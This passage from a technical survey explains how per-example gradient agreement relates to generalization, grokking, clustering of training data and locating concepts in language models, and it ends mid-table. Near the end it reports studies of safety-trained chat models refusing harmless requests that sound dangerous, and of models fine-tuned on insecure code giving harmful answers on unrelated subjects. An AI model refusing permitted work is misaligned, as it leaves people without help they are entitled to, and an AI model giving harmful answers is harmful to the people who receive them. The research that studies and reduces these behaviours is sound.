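Chatterjee and Zielinski also predicted that, at a small enough learning rate, the generalization gap cannot decrease during training. They reasoned that more steps can only reduce stability, and added that if the prediction failed, it would reveal an interesting limitation of the theory. The prediction doesn't follow from the theorem, because the gap can shrink even though the theorem's upper bound on it rises with every step.

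In grokking, a network fits its training data early but performs badly on test data for a long time before improving until it does well on both. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022. Litman and Guo, for example, trained a small transformer on a quarter of all division problems modulo 97. With AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimizer with weight decay, the network needed 29,450 steps to reach 95 percent accuracy on the other problems.

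Grokking can occur without a deep network or an elaborate optimizer. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that it occurs in linear regression with more weights than examples, trained by gradient descent with weight decay. The model overfits early, generalizes poorly for a long time, and eventually reaches an arbitrarily small error on new data. They also showed that training settings can lengthen or remove the delay.

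For example, suppose training on dataset L starts from the weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0), which fit all four training examples by memorization and predict 0 for the held-out one. Without weight decay, every gradient is zero and the weights don't change. Now suppose training uses weight decay with a strength of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.1.

Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly, which creates a small error on every training example. The average gradient corrects this error, and it is four times as strong for the common weight as for each idiosyncratic one. As decay continues to erode the memorized solution, the corrections go mostly to the common weight.

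| Step | Prediction on training examples | Prediction on held-out example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 7,000 | 0.999 | 0.40 |
| 30,000 | 0.999 | 0.76 |
| Limit | 0.999 | 0.80 |

The gap in loss falls from 0.5 to 0.02 while the network's predictions on the training data hardly change. This result contradicts Chatterjee and Zielinski's prediction but fits the mechanism behind it, since they describe weight decay as a background force that only strong directions overcome. Their prediction would be consistent with this example if it covered only training without weight decay, but they stated no such restriction.

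Two interventions suggest that gradient agreement matters in real grokking as well. *Grokfast* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2024) treated each weight's gradient as a signal over time and amplified the part that changes slowly from step to step, which made grokking more than 50 times faster. A component shared by most examples appears in nearly every batch and so changes slowly, while a component from a single example appears only in batches containing that example. Slow gradients are only a proxy for shared ones, though, because *Grokfast* separated the signal by time, not by example.

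Litman and Guo's rule selects for agreement more directly, since it compares the mean of each weight's gradient with the gradient's variance. With this rule, the transformer reached 95 percent accuracy on the division task after 5,950 steps instead of 29,450. Tracking m-coherence through an ordinary grokking run would show whether agreement rises before test accuracy does.

There is some reason to expect alignment to explain why networks generalize. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a transformer learning modular addition develops the parts of a general method before its test performance jumps. The jump comes when the network removes the memorized solution, which had been masking the general one. *GrokAlign* (2025) attributes such jumps, known as grokking, to "alignment", but it means alignment of the matrices that describe how a network's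 outputs respond to its inputs, so its results aren't evidence about per-example gradients.

Whether a network groks also depends on which examples are in the training set. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) kept the network, optimizer and dataset size the same and found a split of the data that reliably prevents grokking. In its account, grokking happens only when the weights that suit the training data partly overlap with those that suit the validation data, and training reaches the overlap late.

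Grokking is unusual, at least in its extreme form. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that in typical large-scale training, test performance closely follows training performance. Grokking is therefore a counterexample to a general rule, but it doesn't show that the gap between training and test performance usually shrinks.

### Flat minima, small weights and simple patterns

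Other explanations of generalization are based on the solution that training reaches. In one, good solutions lie in flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the training loss. In another, gradient descent finds solutions with small weights. Three solutions for L, all with zero training loss, show where these accounts differ.

| Solution | Curvature of the training loss | Sum of squared weights | Held-out prediction |
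|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization: (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | Same for all three | 4 | 0 |
| Gradient descent: (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0.8) | Same for all three | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Median: (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | Same for all three | 1 | 1 |

In a linear model with squared-error loss, the curvature is the same everywhere, so flatness can't distinguish memorization from learning. The size of the weights can, but it ranks the solution found by ordinary gradient descent above the one found using the median gradient, even though the second predicts better.

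Chatterjee and Zielinski also object to explaining generalization by small weights or flat minima. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves every output unchanged. This changes the size of the weights and the measured flatness, but not how well the network generalizes. Neither account explains why training on real data finds solutions that are flat or have small weights, and both need a separate explanation for the small generalization gap at the very start of training.

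Flatness nevertheless has empirical support. Geiping and colleagues found that the changes that improved full-batch training also produced flatter solutions. They also cite a large comparison in which flatness measures were the most promising predictors of generalization.

Alignment and flatness may be connected. Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that generalization depends on whether the minima of different examples coincide, and that a flat overall loss may result from this. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) studies training at learning rates so high that steps nearly overshoot in the most sharply curved direction. Whether a group of examples had a strong effect there depended on whether its gradients added up in a shared direction. Moving the examples by the same distance in random directions removed the effect.

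Simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first, is harder to separate from coherence. Carbonnelle cites work by Devansh Arpit and colleagues, who trained networks from 100 different starting points. After one pass through the data, the networks tended to get the same examples right and the same ones wrong. A pattern shared by many examples would produce this result, whether the pattern is called simple or coherent.

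The two accounts differ when a pattern is common but hard to find. In modular addition, one short rule covers every example, yet networks often memorize the answers before learning it. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes grokking tasks as ones in which a model can change its loss on each example independently. So early in training, the shared rule contributes little to what the examples' gradients have in common.

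## Can alignment reveal categories that nobody labelled?

Fort and colleagues measured whether gradients agreed for classes that people had already named. Researchers can also start without named classes, by computing a gradient for every example, grouping the gradients by direction, and looking at what the examples in each group share. If the examples of an unnamed category push the weights in a common direction, they should form a group.

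*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) tested this on a language model with 19 million non-embedding weights. It took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped their gradients into 400 clusters by angle. In most clusters, the predicted token was always the same, as expected, because a shared target is enough to align gradients. Usually the token also followed for the same reason throughout the cluster. A few clusters were more abstract. In one, every token continued a numerical sequence, although the next number varied.

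### From gradients to atoms

Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, applied the idea to whole documents and allowed each document to belong to several groups. Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, an open language model with about 4 billion weights, on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, in this case 136 of them with 2.2 million weights in total. The method then has five steps:

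1. Compute the gradient of each document's loss at the fine-tuned weights.
2. Rescale the gradients by estimated curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends in each direction.
3. Break the rescaled gradients down into 500 recurring directions, called atoms.
4. Score each atom by how well the gradients of its main documents agree.
5. Convert an atom back into a change to the LoRA weights.

The second step keeps the 50 most sharply curved directions of each matrix, which leaves 6,800 numbers per document. It then divides each number by the square root of the curvature in its direction. Suppose two documents have the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the curvature is 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second. The raw gradients have a cosine of 0.98, which hides the difference between the documents. After rescaling, they are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0.

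The third step, sparse dictionary learning, scales each rescaled gradient $\hat g_i$ to length 1 and approximates it as a sum of a few atoms $d_j$:

$$\hat g_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{500} a_{ij}\,d_j$$

A penalty on the size of the coefficients $a_{ij}$ sets most of them to zero. In the standard version of the method, if only one atom is available and a gradient has a cosine of $c$ with it, the coefficient is $c$ minus the penalty, or zero if $c$ is smaller than the penalty. With a penalty of 0.01, Rosser's typical atom had nonzero coefficients for about 2,500 documents, half the dataset. With 0.1, the value Rosser chose, it had them for about 100. With 1, every coefficient was zero, because no cosine exceeds 1.

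For the score, Rosser takes the 20 documents that use an atom most, a set $S_j$, and averages the cosines of their original gradients:

$$\text{coherence}(j) = \frac{1}{|S_j|\,(|S_j|-1)}\sum_{a\neq b\,\in\, S_j}\cos(g_a, g_b)$$

Despite its name, this score is cosine stiffness within the group, not alpha. If the gradients have equal length, a score of 0.725 corresponds to an m-coherence of 14.8 out of a possible 20, and a score of 0.1 corresponds to an m-coherence of 2.9.

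The gradients come from the finished model, so the atoms show what further training on these documents would change, but are only indirect evidence of which directions training followed earlier. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) instead tracks how each token's loss changes during training. It splits these changes into parts along separate directions in weight space and groups tokens whose parts follow similar curves. On English text, grouping by ordinary loss curves found only one fairly simple skill, continuing nouns made of several tokens. Grouping by the split curves found a similar skill and others, including some learned while the ordinary loss curve was smooth.

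### Tasks, not topics

Of the 500 atoms, 43 scored above 0.1, and five of those scored above 0.5. The top five were for factual questions with short answers (0.725), correcting and editing sentences (0.672), answering yes or no (0.647), basic arithmetic (0.643) and sorting items into several categories (0.614). Atoms for code generation, summarizing, drafting emails and word problems scored lower. Bulleted lists and numbered lists had separate atoms. Two atoms were for replying "Please provide the input" when an instruction didn't include the material it referred to.

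Rosser concludes that the atoms capture types of task rather than topics such as science or history. This agrees with what Ruis and colleagues found for questions that share a procedure. The evidence is informal, though, because Rosser named each atom by reading its top 20 documents. The training data was also a mixture of task types, and Rosser concedes that more natural text might yield different atoms. A stricter test would include the same topics in every task, then count how often documents with the same task share an atom and how often documents with the same topic do.

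The atoms don't match categories one-to-one either. Among the top 50 atoms, three are for grammar correction and five are for code generation. The repeats could be real subtypes, such as families of programming languages, or single categories that the method happened to split.

### Adding and subtracting an atom

Rosser converted five atoms into weight changes, then added and subtracted each one at five strengths. He tested each atom on 100 questions, about 60 that invited the behavior and about 40 that were neutral. A response counted as showing the behavior if it matched a simple text pattern, such as at least two lines starting with a bullet. The table gives the percentage of responses that showed the behavior.

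| Atom | Coherence | Unchanged model | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39 | 51 | 0 |
| Code | 0.201 | 42 | 58 | 28 |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33 | 94 | 0 |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58 | 59 | 8 |

The increase in bulleted lists from 33 to 94 percent is the strongest result. To reach 94 percent, the model must have used bullets on roughly 34 of the 40 neutral questions. A damaged model is unlikely to do that by accident, so this atom controls a behavior that nobody specified in advance.

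The decreases are weaker evidence. At high strengths of the yes/no atom, the model stopped making sense, so it would have stopped giving yes/no answers anyway. Random weight changes of the same size would show how much of the suppression comes from general damage, but Rosser reports no such control. Rosser writes that all five behaviors fell to near zero, although code fell only to 28 percent. The gains of 1 and 5 points are too small to be strong evidence, because each is the best result from ten settings tested on only 100 questions.

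Coherence did not predict the size of the effect. Bulleted and numbered lists had the same score, but one rose by 61 points and the other by 1. Rosser's explanation is that a behavior can't grow much if the model already shows it wherever it fits, and 58 percent is close to the share of questions that invited a list. The score may also be a poor measure, because it uses the original gradients, where sharply curved directions dominate. The two documents in the example above would have a cosine of 0.98, even though rescaling had separated them completely.

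### Groups with a known answer

Nobody knows the right list of atoms for Rosser's dataset, but other work has tested gradient grouping in cases where the groups were known and withheld from the method.

Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, collected solutions to math problems from two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They computed each solution's gradient in a third, smaller model and clustered the gradients. The clusters matched the model that had written each solution with an F1 score of 98.7 percent (F1 combines the share of assigned members that are correct with the share of true members found). Rosser cites this as evidence that gradients recover functional groups. But these groups reflect which model wrote each solution, and two models can differ in layout, length and common phrases as well as in reasoning. Wu and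 colleagues did not report how well a classifier using only the text would do, and it might do just as well.

They then clustered NuminaMath, a mathematics dataset with no known groups, and trained models to specialize by cluster. When allowed repeated attempts at each problem, these models solved up to 10 percent more problems than ordinary models did. The clusters were therefore useful, but this result doesn't establish what they contain. In an earlier experiment on number puzzles, even a random split of the data sometimes helped, though less than a meaningful one.

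*Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) reports a harder test. It clusters gradients separately within each labeled class, so a shared label cannot produce the groups. In one dataset, Waterbirds, the label gives the type of bird (land or water), and the hidden group is the background (also land or water). The paper measures success by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. On Waterbirds, a standard clustering method scored 0.72 on gradients and 0.39 on the image features they were computed from. Another clustering method scored 0.55 on gradients and 0.30 on features for criminal-justice records grouped by race and sex, and 0.26 and 0.21 for online comments grouped by whether they mentioned certain identities.

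The advantage arises largely because the model gets the hidden group wrong, which makes that group's gradients longer. The classifier used on Waterbirds has only one layer, so each gradient is again the prediction error times the features. If it gives a water bird on water a 0.98 probability of being a water bird and one on land only 0.30, the errors are 0.98 − 1 = −0.02 and 0.30 − 1 = −0.70. With features of similar size, the second gradient is about 35 times as long as the first. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients of examples the model already handles well all shrink, so subgroups among those examples become hard to find.

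In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions in which an image generator's pictures vary when the prompt stays the same. They generated two pictures from one prompt and computed how the prompt's embedding would have to change to turn the first into the second. They repeated this 10,000 times per concept and decomposed the resulting gradients. These gradients are taken with respect to the embedding of a word in the prompt, not the network's weights, so they show what varies among a model's pictures of a cat, for example, but not which training examples pushed the weights in the same direction.

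Skierś and colleagues tested the method on artificial pictures of squares, triangles and circles, where they knew which attributes varied. The recovered directions covered 94 to 97 percent of the true ones. About 95 percent of what the method recovered was correct for squares and triangles, and 73 percent for circles. This shows that the method finds the right space, but not that any single direction stands for size or color, because directions that mix the two would score equally well.

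Unlike Rosser, Skierś and colleagues tested random directions. Discovered directions changed the pictures by 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale of perceived difference, while random ones of equal length changed them by 0.07 to 0.10. They also compared their method with SliderSpace, which derives directions from the embeddings of a separate image model. They used each set of directions to restore variety to a faster generator with repetitive output. The better version of their method came closer than SliderSpace to the original generator's range of pictures for all five concepts. A version using principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions of variation, did so for only three. Some directions from both versions had no clear meaning.

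### Would text embeddings find the same groups?

Rosser did not compare the atoms with groups based on text embeddings, which might also have separated arithmetic from grammar correction. *GradientSpace* includes this comparison. Its main dataset has 3,000 examples each from finance, creative writing, code and mathematics. The method clusters the gradients of LoRA weights, trains separate LoRA weights for each cluster, and sends each new question to one of these "experts". The table shows percentage accuracy for Llama 2-7B on the mixed data and on two mathematics datasets.

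| How the training data was grouped | Mixed data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 48.1 | 47.6 | 28.4 |
| At random | 38.3 | 35.4 | 24.3 |
| By text embedding | 53.3 | 53.1 | 32.9 |
| By gradient | 59.1 | 54.7 | 46.8 |

Gradients gave the largest improvement, but embeddings gave about half of it on the mixed data and most of it on GSM8K. Some of the remaining difference may come from the training setup, because the gradient-based experts start from briefly trained LoRA weights, which itself improves results.

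Judging from their most typical words, four of the seven clusters resemble the four original sources, and the other three mix sources. Of the first four, one has "stock" and "tax", another has "def" and "return", a third has "happy" and "girl", and the fourth has the notation for fractions and roots. One of the mixed clusters combines "function" and "return" with "price" and "calculate", which suggests step-by-step calculation in both code and finance.

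The text of a question contains nearly all the information needed to identify its gradient cluster. A small classifier given only the question picks the right cluster 99.4 percent of the time, and comparing the question's embedding with the average embedding of each cluster works 95.1 percent of the time. *GradientSpace* nevertheless presents these clusters as something that text similarity misses, partly because text similarity and gradient similarity barely correlate. Gradients seem to help in choosing where to draw the boundaries between clusters, since clustering the embeddings directly produces different ones.

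### Format, length and shared words

The documents in a discovered group may share a gradient direction for reasons that have little to do with a concept. Four of Rosser's five most coherent atoms involve short, formulaic answers, whose format alone could produce a high score. Suppose the loss covers a one-word answer and the marker that ends the response, and two documents have different word gradients but the same marker gradient. If these three gradients are equally long and perpendicular to one another, the documents' total gradients have a cosine of 0.5, entirely because of the marker. The marker would contribute far less in a 200-word essay. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with rewritten questions, gradients followed the answer format much more than the task.

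The atom for missing input may be another case. When Rosser suppressed it, the model answered "Okay." instead of asking for the material. Strengthening it made responses longer. Rosser suggests that the atom captures the difference between terse and wordy answers.

Length also affects the measurements. *LESS* (2024), a method for selecting training data, averages the gradients of all tokens in an answer, and this average tends to be smaller for longer answers. Dot products therefore favor short examples, so *LESS* uses cosines instead. Cosines don't remove every effect of length, because averaging over more tokens also changes a gradient's direction. *Spokes* (2026) selected varied documents for training, and cut every text to at most 768 tokens before comparing them. The full documents chosen by gradient still averaged 1,482 tokens, compared with 1,136 for those chosen by embedding and 1,230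 for a random sample. *Spokes* attributes this to the natural variety of the data, but it means gradients and embeddings can favor different lengths even under the same limit.

Shared words are harder to dismiss as a confound, because the gradients they produce depend on context. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) compared the gradients that different sentences produced for the word "not". The similarity was 0.34 for one pair of sentences and −0.05 for another pair in which the word played a different role.

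In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) found the same sensitivity to context with a related method. They slightly disturbed a model's weights and measured how changes in its parts varied together with its loss on each token. In a model with 14 million weights, this produced 510 clusters of tokens. An asterisk used for multiplication and one used for formatting fell into different clusters, while different variable names after a multiplication sign fell into the same one. About half the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, which decompose a model's internal activity instead of its response to training. Tokens from the same cluster were also grouped together in larger models, whereas random sets of tokens were not.

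Translations offer a cleaner test, because they keep the meaning and replace most of the words. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of 1,000 English texts with those of their Chinese, French and German translations, using pairs of unrelated English texts as a baseline. In weaker models, a text was often no more aligned with its translation than with an unrelated English text. In more capable models, translations were consistently more aligned than unrelated texts, and this difference also developed during training. The groups that gradients reveal may therefore depend on the model, with language and capitalization dominating in small models and meaning counting for more in capable ones. However, a text and its translation share the same content, so they are much more closely related than two texts that merely belong to the same category.

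### What the other 457 atoms might be

Most of Rosser's atoms scored below 0.1, and Rosser regards the majority as noise or overly broad mixtures. The cutoff is not a natural boundary, because some atoms just below it are recognizable, such as database and web code at 0.096 and general-knowledge questions at 0.084.

A low score also doesn't mean that a direction is unimportant in training. If 100 documents have gradients of equal length and an average cosine of 0.05, their m-coherence is about 6, so one document's gradient still helps the equivalent of six documents. Broad categories might share a weak component like this, which only adds up over many examples. A rare category may have too few members among 5,000 documents to form an atom.

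But a score near 0.1 might not indicate a group. Kazdan and colleagues describe each gradient as the sum of a global part shared by all texts, a part for the meaning, and a part for the surface form. If the global part makes up 10 percent of each gradient's squared length, the gradients of two otherwise unrelated documents have a cosine of 0.1. Rosser does not subtract the average gradient or report the score of 20 randomly chosen documents, so we don't know the baseline score.

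The global part can also hide finer groups. In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found that 50 directions accounted for 87 to 89 percent of the variance in gradients from long mathematical solutions. They ranked training examples by similarity to sets of problems from five sources, then tried to identify the source from the ranking alone. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Rankings based on the 50 directions gave 56 percent accuracy, and removing those directions and the average gradient raised it to 71 percent. Rosser's rescaling has a similar purpose, but it keeps only the most sharply curved directions and so may discard some of the finer differences.

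The number of atoms was also a choice, and a method set to find 500 will return 500 whether or not the data contain that many patterns. Running the method separately on two random halves of the documents would help distinguish real patterns from noise. An atom that appears in both halves and has higher coherence than random groups of documents is unlikely to be noise, even if its coherence is only 0.05.

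## Can a shared direction show where an abstract category is learned?

Adding Rosser's atom for bulleted lists to the weights made the model write more lists, so the atom passes one demanding test. But it is a single direction across 136 matrices, and it doesn't show which layers changed most when the model learned to write lists, or which layers the model uses to write them.

### Three meanings of "locate"

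A claim to have located a category in a network, such as refusals or lies, can mean that:

1. the gradients of its examples share a direction in weight space,
2. certain layers or weights contain most of that direction, or
3. the trained network relies on certain parts when it handles the category.

The second and third can differ even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model's output is $uwx$, where $x$ is the input and $u$ and $w$ are the weights. The input and target are both 1, $w$ is 1 and $u$ is 0.1. With the squared-error loss used earlier, the gradient is −0.9 for $u$ and −0.09 for $w$. The next step moves $u$ ten times as far as $w$, and $u$ accounts for 99 percent of the squared gradient length. But the model relies on both weights equally, since setting either one to zero makes the output zero.

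Swapping the two values leaves the output unchanged but gives $w$ the 99 percent instead. A large gradient in one layer may therefore reflect the scale of the neighboring weights more than the category.

The first two meanings also refer to a particular moment, so finding where the model learned a category requires gradients from checkpoints saved during training or the weight changes themselves.

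### From a category to a map of layers

A simple procedure starts with examples of the category, $C$, and a set of controls, $K$, that match them in length, format and other incidental features. It subtracts the average gradient of the controls from that of the category and measures how much of the difference lies in each layer $\ell$:

$$d = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C} g_i - \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{j\in K} g_j, \qquad \text{share}_\ell = \frac{|d_\ell|^2}{\sum_k |d_k|^2}$$

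The example below uses invented numbers to compare refusals with other short, apologetic replies, which serve as controls. In each group of layers, the first entry of the average gradient represents what all short replies have in common, and the second represents what only refusals share.

| Layers | Refusals | Controls | Difference | Share before subtraction | Share after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
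| Early | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 2% | 0% |
| Middle | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 12% | 80% |
| Late | (6, 1) | (6, 0) | (0, 1) | 86% | 20% |

Most of the refusal gradient in the late layers comes from producing a short apology of any kind, so without the controls, refusals seem to be learned there. The choice of controls therefore partly defines the category. If the controls were long, helpful answers, subtracting their gradients would leave the effect of brevity in the result.

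Noise can distort the map because averaging $n$ gradients shrinks the components specific to individual examples only by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose these components have length 1 in some layer and each group has 100 examples. Noise alone then gives $d$ a squared length of about 0.02 in that layer, twice the contribution of a real difference of length 0.1. One remedy is to compute $d$ separately on two halves of the data and take the dot product of the two results in each layer, which noise doesn't inflate on average. If the model trains with Adam, the map should use Adam's steps instead of raw gradients.

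Any two groups of examples give some difference, so the direction has to pass further tests.

| Test | With refusals | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out members | New refusals | The direction fits only the examples used to find it |
| Different wording or format | Long refusals, or refusals in another language | The direction follows words such as "sorry" |
| Near-miss non-members | Apologies for not knowing an answer | The direction belongs to a broader category |
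| Shuffled categories | Refusals and controls mixed at random | Any two groups would look this different |
| A change to the weights | A step against $d$, which should make refusals more likely | The direction has little control over refusing, or affects much else |

For the first three tests, the dot product of a new example's gradient with $d$ predicts how much a small step against $d$ would lower that example's loss. The last test needs a check on unrelated abilities and a comparison with a random weight change of equal size. Even a direction that passes all five tests is evidence only for the first meaning of "locate". Testing the map would require changing the weights one layer at a time, and finding out what the model relies on would require disabling parts of it.

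The procedure can also miss a category that the network learns well, because the gradients from two halves of its members can point in opposite directions and cancel. Looking for several directions avoids this but is more likely to pick up other categories.

### Refusals in chat models

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied real refusals in three chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights to learn why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradients of harmful requests paired with refusals were very similar, while those of ordinary requests varied more.

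Chen and colleagues extracted ten main directions from the gradients of one set of harmful requests. Across the three models, these directions accounted for 82 to 89 percent of the squared length of the average gradient for 200 other harmful requests. This is a good result on held-out requests, although an average of 200 gradients is much easier to capture than a single gradient.

They also paired each harmless but dangerous-sounding request with two replies, a refusal and a helpful answer. The gradients of harmful requests aligned more closely with those of the refusal version. The request was the same in both versions, so the reply must account for the difference. At least part of the shared direction therefore reflects refusing, whether or not the request is harmful. For 70 to 84 percent of these harmless requests, the ten directions were enough to predict that a small training step on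 harmful requests would make refusal more likely relative to the helpful answer.

To reduce such refusals, Chen and colleagues removed the ten directions from the gradients of the harmless examples and trained the model to represent the two kinds of request differently. The model answered 95 percent of the harmless requests in one benchmark when they trained only layers 12 to 22, and 84 percent when they trained only layers 14 to 24. The comparison is useful for choosing which layers to train, but it doesn't show where the model would learn to refuse in ordinary training, because the researchers decided in advance which layers could change.

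### GRADIEND: one number for each gradient

*GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) trains a small network to find the direction instead of subtracting averages. The category must be one side of a contrast, such as female and male. For a sentence about Alice with its pronoun masked, the method computes one gradient with "she" as the target and another with "he". The rest of the sentence stays the same, so each example has its own matched control.

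GRADIEND receives the gradient for the correct word, $g_+$, and has to predict how it differs from the gradient for the other word, $g_-$. All the information must pass through a single number, $h$:

$$h = \tanh(W_e\cdot g_+ + b_e), \qquad g_+ - g_- \approx h\,W_d + b_d$$

The vector $W_d$ has one entry for every weight studied in the language model, so it is a direction in weight space. Tanh limits $h$ to values between −1 and 1, so $h$ can settle near −1 for one side of the contrast and near 1 for the other.

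They mostly did. Drechsel and Herbold tested seven models, from DistilBERT to versions of Llama with 3 billion weights, on gender, race and religion. For gender, the correlation between $h$ and the correct side averaged 0.98 on held-out examples. The correlation averaged 0.88 when they added masked words unrelated to gender, which should give an $h$ of 0.

The encoder might reach these figures just by recognizing the target word, because "she" and "he" act as shared labels. Drechsel and Herbold left out the model's prediction layer, but this only partly controls for that possibility. The results for race are more interesting because some target words were new. GRADIEND versions trained to separate Black from White often treated words for Asian people as if the contrast were between White and non-White, which memorizing the training words alone can't explain.

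Adding a multiple of the learned direction to the weights changed the models' behavior. Drechsel and Herbold tried 240 combinations of strength and input for each direction and could make a model favor female pronouns, favor male ones, or treat them about equally. On two tests of gender bias, GRADIEND ranked above the other methods that only change weights, but below some methods that correct the model's representations afterwards. For race and religion, one of the two tests showed no significant improvement from any method.

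### A grammatical rule or pairs of words?

In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) used GRADIEND to study whether language models choose German articles by a rule. The article depends on the noun's gender and its case, which marks its role in the sentence. Several combinations of gender and case share an article. For example, "der" is used with masculine nominative, feminine dative and feminine genitive nouns.

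This overlap provides a good test of how the model represents gender and case. Suppose a direction changes "der" to "die" for masculine nouns in the nominative, as if they were feminine. If the model represents gender and case separately, the change should not affect "der" before a feminine noun in the dative, since that noun is already feminine. If the model has instead learned associations between particular words and contexts, the change may also affect other uses of "der".

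The researchers trained GRADIEND on many such changes in six models, then applied each direction at a strength that kept at least 99 percent of the model's performance on neutral text. The table shows how much three of the directions raised the probability of "die" in GermanBERT, in percentage points. An asterisk marks the type of sentence each direction was trained to change.

| Change from "der" to "die" | Masculine nominative | Feminine genitive | Feminine dative | Neutral text |
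|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine to feminine, in the nominative | 0.04* | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Dative to accusative, for feminine nouns | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.33* | 0.09 |
| Genitive to accusative, for feminine nouns | 0.66 | 1.85* | 1.40 | 0.18 |

The last direction was meant to change the case of feminine nouns, but it clearly affected masculine ones too, raising the probability of "die" before them. The shifts in the first row are much harder to interpret because they are tiny and the average rose just as much on neutral text, although that rise was not statistically significant.

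Drechsel and colleagues also compared the 1,000 largest entries of $W_d$ for different directions. They grouped directions that swap the same two articles and recorded the highest overlap between any two directions in each group. Averaged over the six models, this overlap was between 75 and 90 percent. In a control group whose grammatical forms all use different articles, it was 39 percent. Even the smallest model has 109 million weights, so random sets of 1,000 would hardly overlap. Some of the selected weights are therefore probably involved in choosing articles in general.

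The paper concludes that a purely rule-based account is probably not enough and that the models rely at least partly on memorized associations. The weights it identifies are associated more with a pair of words than with a gender or a case, and it doesn't find a separate place for the rule. The largest model, with 3.2 billion weights, showed less spillover.

Two features of the method weaken this conclusion. First, directions that swap the same two articles have the same target words. Even a model with a perfect rule would need some common weights to output "der" or "die", so overlap in those weights is little evidence of how the model chose between them. Second, GRADIEND's training doesn't require a direction that leaves other sentences unchanged. For other grammatical forms, the correct output during training is zero, which the encoder can supply by setting $h$ to 0. The researchers then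 add the direction to the weights permanently, so it affects every sentence. The spillover shows that these directions aren't specific, but the models may have more specific ones.

### Concept Energy during pretraining

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used a newer measure to track concepts through training in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They examined 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion weights. They chose 12 linguistic concepts in advance, including parts of speech, types of named entity and word frequency.

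For each concept, they trained a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the concept from the network's activations (the internal signals it computes for a given text). The probe's weights define a small set of directions, the concept subspace. They then computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, which shows how the loss would change if the signals themselves changed. If $U$ projects a gradient onto a concept subspace with $k$ of the $D$ activation dimensions, the subspace's share of the squared gradient length is

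$$\pi = \frac{\sum_i |U g_i|^2}{\sum_i |g_i|^2}, \qquad \text{engagement} = \log_2\frac{\pi}{k/D}$$

A random subspace of the same size would have an engagement of about 0. Concept Energy is the engagement for the real concept minus the engagement for a control task, in which each word receives a random label. The control matters because a probe can do well by memorizing a label for each word. For example, ten directions out of 1,000 should contain 1 percent of the squared length by chance. If the real concept's directions contain 4 percent and the control's contain 2 percent, their engagements are 2 and 1, and Concept Energy is 1.

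Wang and colleagues found that Concept Energy's first peak came before the steepest rise in the probe's accuracy (again minus the control's score) for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. This suggests that the loss becomes sensitive to a concept's directions before the concept becomes easy to read from the activations.

The order depends on which point on the curve is used, though. Many of the curves have more than one peak, and choosing the first makes an early date more likely. With the highest peak instead, Concept Energy came first for 8 concepts in one model and 7 in the other. With the point where half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated, it came first for only 4 in each model.

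Concept Energy also can't show whether examples push in the same direction, because it sums squared gradient lengths, so opposed gradients add to the total instead of canceling. Its gradients are for activations, not weights, so they are only the error factor in the product that Papyan used. A peak in one layer therefore doesn't show which weights are learning the concept. Wang and colleagues also warn that their measure isn't evidence that the model uses a concept.

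### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. If a shared direction causes this effect, known as emergent misalignment, that direction must be quite abstract, because the code and the harmful answers have few words in common.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, looked for it with 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. They collected harmful answers from models fine-tuned on the insecure code, then scored each code example by how similar its gradient was to the gradients of those answers. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, where 50 is chance.

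| Model computing the gradients | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After, with the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion weights | 55.2 | 60.4 | 24.7 |
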